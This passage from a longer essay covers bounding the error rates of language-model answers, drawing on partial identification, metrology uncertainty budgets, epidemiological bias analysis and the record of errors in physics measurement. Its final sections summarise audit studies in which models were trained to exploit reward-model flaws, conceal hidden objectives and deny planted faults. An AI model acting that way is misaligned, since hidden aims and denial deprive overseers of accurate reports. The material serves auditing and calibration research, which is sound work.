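A pharmacy wants to ask a model whether two medicines are dangerous to take together, and to act only on unanimous answers. Its pharmacists check a random 300 of the unanimous answers to last year's questions and find no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate on such questions is below about 1%.

But 20% of this year's questions involve medicines that are new on the market, and the sample included none of those. Let p₁ be the error rate for the older medicines and p₂ the rate for the new ones. The overall rate is

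p = 0.8·p₁ + 0.2·p₂

The check limits p₁ to at most 1% but doesn't limit p₂, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

Economists call this a worst-case bound. It belongs to the study of partial identification, which the econometrician Charles Manski has developed since the late 1980s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions confine it to a range narrower than all the logical possibilities but wider than a single point. When some outcomes are missing and nothing is known about why, the range is as wide as the missing share. Even if the pharmacy knew that p₁ was exactly 0.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20.4%. Checking 30,000 answers about older medicines instead of 300 would not bring the upper limit below 20%.

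To get a tighter bound, the pharmacy has to assume something about the new medicines:

| Assumption about the new medicines | Upper limit on the overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.8% |
| At most 15% of the answers are wrong | 3.8% |
| The model does as well as on older medicines | 1.0% |

The bound falls from 20.8% to 3.8% only because someone judged that the error rate for new medicines is no higher than 15%. The checked answers contribute 0.8 percentage points of the 3.8%, and the judged limit contributes the other 3.0. If the true rate for new medicines is 40%, the bound should have been 8.8%.

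If the pharmacy simply quoted the 1%, it would implicitly be making the assumption in the last row. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and lists extrapolation from untenable assumptions among the common causes of false certainty in policy research. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and the narrowest bound in the table needs the strongest assumption.

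An old objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran had dismissed the resulting figures as too large. A bound of 20.8% is also of little use to a pharmacy that only wants to know how far to trust the model, but the calculation shows that new medicines account for most of it. If the pharmacy stops using the model for new medicines, the bound for the remaining questions is 1%, and it requires no judgement about new medicines.

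Labels for the missing group are better still. Suppose the pharmacists check 50 answers about new medicines and find no errors. Then p₂ is below 5.8%, and the overall limit is 2.0%. Each of the two limits combined here has 95% confidence, so the overall limit is guaranteed only 90%. Using 97.5% limits instead guarantees 95% and raises the overall limit to 2.4%. A single random sample of 350 from this year's questions would have been more efficient, since no errors in it would put the overall rate below 0.9%.

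### Narrowing a range from both ends

If two ranges apply to the same quantity, that quantity must lie where they overlap. Manski gives an example with three groups of patients, each treated by a different clinician. The groups' data are consistent with survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If we can credibly assume that all three groups have the same survival rate, that rate must be between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40–70%, does not affect this result.

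The pharmacy can get a lower limit without labels by asking about each pair of medicines in both orders, since the correct answer is the same either way. If the model gives contradictory unanimous answers for 4% of the pairs that include a new medicine, one of the two answers for each of those pairs is wrong and the other is right. So at least 2% and at most 98% of its answers about new medicines are wrong. If customers mention the medicines in either order equally often, the overall error rate is at least 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, and the upper limit falls from 20.8% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 98% = 20.4%. This range is still too wide to be of much use.

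Worst-case bounds need a natural limit. An error rate can't exceed 100%, but an estimate of a boiling point could in principle be wrong by any number of degrees. Manski notes that when outcomes are unbounded, an analysis without assumptions gives no information about their average. For numerical beliefs, someone therefore always has to assume a limit on the unchecked errors.

### One standard deviation or separate limits

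The chemist could also have added the limits of the two judged components directly, as Colclough recommended, instead of taking their root sum of squares. That gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 °C. Adding twice the statistical uncertainty, another 1.0 °C, widens the interval from ±1.7 °C to ±2.6 °C.

The JCGM prefers the narrower kind of interval because overstating an uncertainty can lead a laboratory to buy a more expensive instrument than it needs, or a factory to throw away good products. Someone who needs more safety can multiply the realistic uncertainty by a larger factor, as long as they state the factor. The JCGM also warns against putting the largest conceivable errors into the root sum of squares, because the result has no clear meaning and nobody can use it in a later calculation.

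These reasons matter less to someone who will act once on one value and for whom an error would be serious. The wider interval then seems the better choice, even though it is probably too wide.

The chemist doesn't have to choose between the two intervals for every reader. Readers can calculate either one from the full budget, but they can't recover the limits from "±1.7 °C" alone. This is a good reason to follow JCGM's advice to list every component, explain how it was evaluated, and err on the side of giving too much information.

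The pharmacy has less of a choice. Chances of error add directly, so its bound is already a sum of separate limits.

### Quantitative bias analysis

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have a third approach. Their studies can include tens of thousands of people, so the random error may be small while biases remain. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, points out that conventional results reflect only random error and leave readers to judge the biases informally. Quantitative bias analysis replaces this informal judgement with a calculation, often a simulation:

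1. List the likely biases and write down how each would change the result.
2. Give the size of each bias a probability distribution, based on outside evidence or expert opinion.
3. Draw one value from each distribution and correct the result for all of them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the median and the range that contains 95% of the corrected results.

*Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* (Lash, 2007) applied this to a study of licensed pesticide users. After full adjustment, the original study found that users of the weedkiller glyphosate developed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at 2.6 times the rate of other participants, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 9.4. Adjusting only for age gave 1.1. Lash argued that most of the increase came from dropping participants with missing data, and therefore started from 1.1. The simulation allowed for other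 differences between users and non-users, which could multiply the ratio by 1 to 1.56, and for mistakes about who had used glyphosate. The median result was 1.5, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 8.9.

Lash describes this range as 66% wider than the original interval, based on the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, which rose from 13 to 22. The difference between the limits fell slightly, from 8.7 to 8.5. The drop in the central estimate seems more important. Lash had received consulting fees from Monsanto, which made glyphosate, and a pesticide industry group partly funded the work. But the paper lists every distribution it used, so a sceptic can replace them and rerun the analysis.

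Simulating the chemist's budget in this way gives ±1.6 °C, almost the same as the root sum of squares. For the pharmacy, suppose every error rate from 0 to 15% is equally likely for the new medicines, and every rate for the older ones was equally likely before the check. The median overall rate is then 1.8%, and 95% of the simulated rates are below 3.2%. That limit is a little lower than the 3.8% from adding the limits, but the simulation requires a judgement about the whole distribution instead of only its upper end.

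Simulation is more valuable when biases affect one another. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data about breastfeeding and childhood asthma. The true risk ratio was 0.51, so breastfeeding roughly halved the risk, but biases moved the typical estimate to 0.73. Correcting for any one bias barely improved the estimate or made it worse, while correcting for all of them together gave 0.50.

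That success depended on giving the analysis the correct model of each bias, which a real analyst wouldn't have. When Wijesuriya and colleagues analysed a real study of the same question, the approaches gave only slightly different results. Still, biases in tests of language models can also interact. For example, a judge model may make more mistakes on questions where the answer key is wrong, and correcting for the judge and the key separately wouldn't account for this.

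When there are no data on the size of a bias, *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* proposes basing its distribution on the judgement of experts, who first go through a checklist of possible causes and then mark a range for each bias on a scale. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, each assessor marked a range that they thought twice as likely to contain the bias as not. For such a two-in-three range, metrologists set u equal to the half-width. If the chemist's ±1.0 °C were a range of this kind and not a firm limit, its u would be 1.0 °C instead of 0.58 °C, and the final interval would grow from ±1.7 to ±2.3 °C.

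Few researchers do this. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* reviewed medical trials that compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial, a bias-prone design, and found a quantitative bias analysis in only two of them (1.1%). Lash, Fox and colleagues argue in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* that, besides producing a final number, listing the biases and assigning values to them counteracts overconfidence.

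### What each kind of evidence can supply

A complete budget needs an upper limit for every source of error, and most kinds of evidence can't provide one by themselves. For stable answers, they can supply the following, leaving aside upper limits that are too high to be useful:

| Evidence | Direction of the error | Size of the error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | No | No | No | No |
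| Bias audit | Only if the neutral point is known | Only the difference that the tested feature makes | Yes, if answers that should match differ | Only for the tested feature, under similar prompts |
| Reference answers | Yes | Yes, on the tested questions | Yes, after allowing for errors in the key | Only with a judged limit for other questions |
| Held-out ground truth | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Yes | Yes, for the average or the error rate of the sampled population |
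| Provenance check | Yes, if the source's error is known | Yes, if the source's error is known | Only if the model clearly used that source | Only if the source's error has a known limit and the model clearly used it |
| Probe | No | No | No | Only with labelled stable errors |
| Comparison of models | No | No | Yes, from disagreements and contradictions | Only with labels |

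## How far a bound based on judgement can be trusted

The chemist's budget has a line for every source of error the chemist thought of, but none for an effect that nobody has recognised. JCGM accept this limit and assume the laboratory has made every effort to find such effects. They also leave out blunders, such as recording the wrong number.

A careful search can still miss an effect. Physicists had been measuring the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle, at the Large Electron Positron collider for five years when better monitoring revealed unexpected changes in the accelerator's magnetic field. The cause, which they had not considered, was current leaking from electric railway lines and flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe (Bailey, 2016, *Not Normal*).

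Nobody could have estimated the size of that effect without first thinking of trains as a possible cause. But we can estimate how large unrecognised errors usually are if we have a record of earlier ones. Such an estimate is about the people who draw up uncertainty budgets and how often their stated uncertainties have turned out to be too small.

### The record of physics

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of a 1986 article) gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron in 1912. His result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Type B evaluation depends on outside values like this one.

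According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were outside their 98% confidence intervals, when only 2% should have been. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

Bailey's study is much larger, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

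z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the errors are independent and normal, and the stated uncertainties are right, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never exceed 5. The actual figures were:

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | 95% of pairs have z below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
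| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

A rough way to allow for unrecognised effects is to use the last column to choose a coverage factor based on past disagreements, instead of the usual 2. The chemist's combined uncertainty was 0.84 °C, so the interval would widen from ±1.7 °C to ±2.9 °C with the medical factor, or to ±7.6 °C with the laboratory factor.

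No one has a comparable record for uncertainty budgets of language model beliefs, so it isn't obvious which factor to use. The factors also describe only how far measurements are from each other. Several measurements can agree and all be wrong, so Bailey treats the historical record as only a lower bound on how common large errors are.

Skill is limited protection against extreme disagreements between measurements. Six leading national laboratories had few extreme disagreements when they compared physical standards, such as those for mass and length, but they were much more common when the same laboratories did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. Leaving out measurements from before 2000 didn't reduce the problem in most fields.

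Bailey suggests that researchers look for errors by checking whether their results are consistent, so the errors that survive are the ones these checks missed. A simple model of this process produces about the right number of extreme disagreements if there are few independent checks. That seems realistic, because checks usually share people, equipment or methods. Similarly, a reference comparison and a bias audit of a language model are worth less than two independent checks if they rely on the same judge model.

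People's judgements of ordinary quantities are also overconfident. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues) collects experiments in which people gave probability distributions for known quantities, such as the distance between two places. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 5% to 50% of the time, when it should have done so 2% of the time.

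How the question is asked seems to matter. In a 1978 experiment in their table, the true value was outside the range 34% of the time when people named values to match given probabilities, and 5% of the time when they gave probabilities for given values. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that the chemist should propose a range of ±1.0 °C and ask an expert how likely the error is to be inside it, rather than ask for the limits.

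### When agreement is misleading

Before 1973, six measurements of |η₊₋|, which describes a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, agreed reasonably well with each other. According to Henrion and Fischhoff, later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes the same pattern for the speed of light. Measurements clustered around one value for years, then jumped to another, often many error bars away. One likely reason is that experimenters keep looking for errors while their result disagrees with earlier ones, and stop once it agrees.

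There is some evidence for this explanation. Henrion and Fischhoff found one quantity whose measurements were too close together for their stated uncertainties, with only a 1 in 200 chance of such close agreement. It was the ratio of two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and everyone knew it should equal one.

Evaluators of language models face the same temptation. Someone who expects a model to be accurate may check the answer key carefully after a bad result and hardly at all after a good one. Physicists have a remedy called blind analysis. Jeng describes how Fairbank's group measured the electric charge on small metal spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the electron's charge, very close to the thirds expected from free quarks. The group then added a random number to the original data, repeated the calculations without knowing the number, and removed it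 only at the end. The results were then +0.189 and +0.253, which matched no major theory.

A colleague could do the same for the chemist by adding a secret number to all the reference values. The chemist would then have to decide which compounds to exclude and which corrections to make before seeing whether the model looked accurate.

### Widening the uncertainty when results disagree

Disagreement between independent results is a sign that their stated uncertainties are too small. JCGM says a laboratory should then revise its model of the measurement. If nobody can find the cause, there are two common ways to widen the uncertainties.

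The older one takes its name from Raymond Birge, an American physicist who, according to Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, began the systematic revision of the physical constants in 1929. For n results x_i with uncertainties u_i and a weighted mean x̄, the Birge ratio is

R = √( Σ [(x_i − x̄)/u_i]² / (n − 1) )

The Birge ratio compares how widely a set of results is scattered with the scatter expected from their stated uncertainties. It should be close to 1 if those uncertainties are realistic. If it is 3, the results are scattered about three times as widely as expected, and analysts multiply every uncertainty by 3.

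The second method adds the same extra component, τ, to the uncertainty of every result, so that each uncertainty becomes √(u_i² + τ²). One chooses τ just large enough to explain the scatter. This component is called dark uncertainty, a term Bailey credits to Thompson and Ellison. In 6 of 28 international comparisons they examined, the actual scatter was more than five times that expected from the stated uncertainties.

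The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one laboratory reports 100.0 ± 0.1 and another reports 106 ± 2, where both uncertainties are standard uncertainties:

| Method | First result | Second result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 106 ± 2 | 100.0 ± 0.1 |
| Birge ratio (R = 3.0) | 100.0 ± 0.3 | 106 ± 6 | 100.0 ± 0.3 |
| Dark uncertainty (τ = 4.0) | 100.0 ± 4.0 | 106 ± 4.5 | 102.7 ± 3.0 |

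The Birge ratio keeps the relative weights, so the first laboratory still determines the combined result almost entirely. Keeping the weights makes sense if both laboratories underestimated their uncertainties by the same factor. Dark uncertainty makes more sense if each has an unrecognised error of roughly the same size, because a precise instrument doesn't protect against that. With only two results, we can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

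Both methods need independent results, because a shared error adds nothing to the scatter. With language models, the Birge ratio can be falsely reassuring. In the earlier archive example, each model's date had a standard uncertainty of 6 years, but the five dates had a standard deviation of only 4.2 years. The Birge ratio is 4.2/6, or about 0.7, which would suggest that the uncertainties were too large.

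Another option is to make every uncertainty wide enough from the start. Grégis describes a long dispute among physicists about whether stated uncertainties should favour safety or precision. Those who preferred precision argued that science progresses by correcting its errors. Narrow uncertainties probably help with this, because they make disagreements easier to notice. But a pharmacy that has to act on an answer today can't wait for errors to be corrected.

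### The art of testing assumptions

Seryakov's essay calls the estimation of systematic errors an art and gives an example of how easily an overlooked choice can change a conclusion. Seryakov had Llama 3.1 8B play a hand of two-player poker against an opponent who was identified only by name. With one male and one female name, the model's decisions differed, and it looked sexist. Seryakov then tried ten names, 400 times each. The model now seemed to react to particular names instead of to gender, playing more aggressively against Charlotte and less aggressively against Emma. When Seryakov raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the bias moved to different names and sometimes changed direction.

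Some of these changes may be due to chance. Ten names at two temperatures give 20 comparisons, and about one of them would look significant at the 5% level even if names had no effect.

Seryakov advises looking for conditions that shouldn't affect the result and varying them. If the result changes, researchers can either add the change to the uncertainty or state that the conclusion holds only under the tested conditions. Seryakov admits that this makes research about ten times slower. The method also has the same weakness as a bias audit, since someone has to think of the condition first.

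Regular monitoring can reveal an effect that nobody has thought of, as it did with the trains. JCGM recommend check standards, objects that a laboratory measures repeatedly to see whether anything has changed. For a language model, a fixed set of questions with known answers could serve this purpose. If the error rate jumps after an update, something is wrong, even if nobody knows what. A fault that was present from the beginning and affects only other questions would still go unnoticed.

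### Testing judgement with planted faults

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well people can find a hidden fault in a language model by planting one. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this aim hidden. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

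Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams searched for the same fault, so the result is little evidence about other faults. *AuditBench* (2026) covers more faults, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator found behaviours more easily when researchers had planted them using synthetic documents than when researchers had trained the model on examples of the behaviour. The success rate therefore depends partly on how the fault got into the model.

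Both studies concern hidden aims and behaviours instead of mistaken beliefs, but a similar test could calibrate judged bounds:

1. One group plants constant errors of different sizes in some copies of a model and leaves other copies alone.
2. A second group, which doesn't know which copies are which, draws up an uncertainty budget for each answer and states a 95% interval.
3. The first group reveals the true values, and both groups count how many intervals contain them.

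The unchanged copies matter because a group that suspected every answer would otherwise get a perfect score. If 30 of 40 intervals for planted errors contain the true value, and 38 would have if all were 2.5 times as wide, the group should widen its future intervals by that factor. The chemist's ±1.7 °C would then become ±4.2 °C. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's intervals miss at most 5% of the time takes more work, because 59 in a row would need to contain the true value.

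A team can also use its success rate on planted faults to estimate how many natural faults remain. If it finds 30 of 40 planted faults and 9 natural ones, there are probably about 9/0.75 = 12 natural faults in total, so 3 remain to be found. But if natural faults are only half as likely to be found as planted ones, there are about 24, and 15 remain.

Planted faults may well be easier to find than natural ones. The teams know there is probably something to look for, and the planting can leave traces, such as the unusual wording in the synthetic documents that researchers have used to implant false facts. The person who plants a fault must also have thought of it, so the test can't include effects nobody would think of. Having outsiders choose the faults would help a little.

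Researchers sometimes plant a fault in a model and train the model to deny it, which makes the fault harder to find than an ordinary mistake. For example, a model that mistakenly believes aluminium is the lightest structural metal will say so when asked, and a table of densities is enough to expose the error.

A simpler test avoids planting anything. A colleague could choose 60 compounds with known boiling points, hide the measured values, and ask the chemist to draw up a budget for each of the model's answers. This would test the chemist's judgement on natural errors, including those whose causes nobody has recognised. The compounds would have to resemble the ones the chemist wants to know about, but measured compounds are more likely to be in the model's training data.
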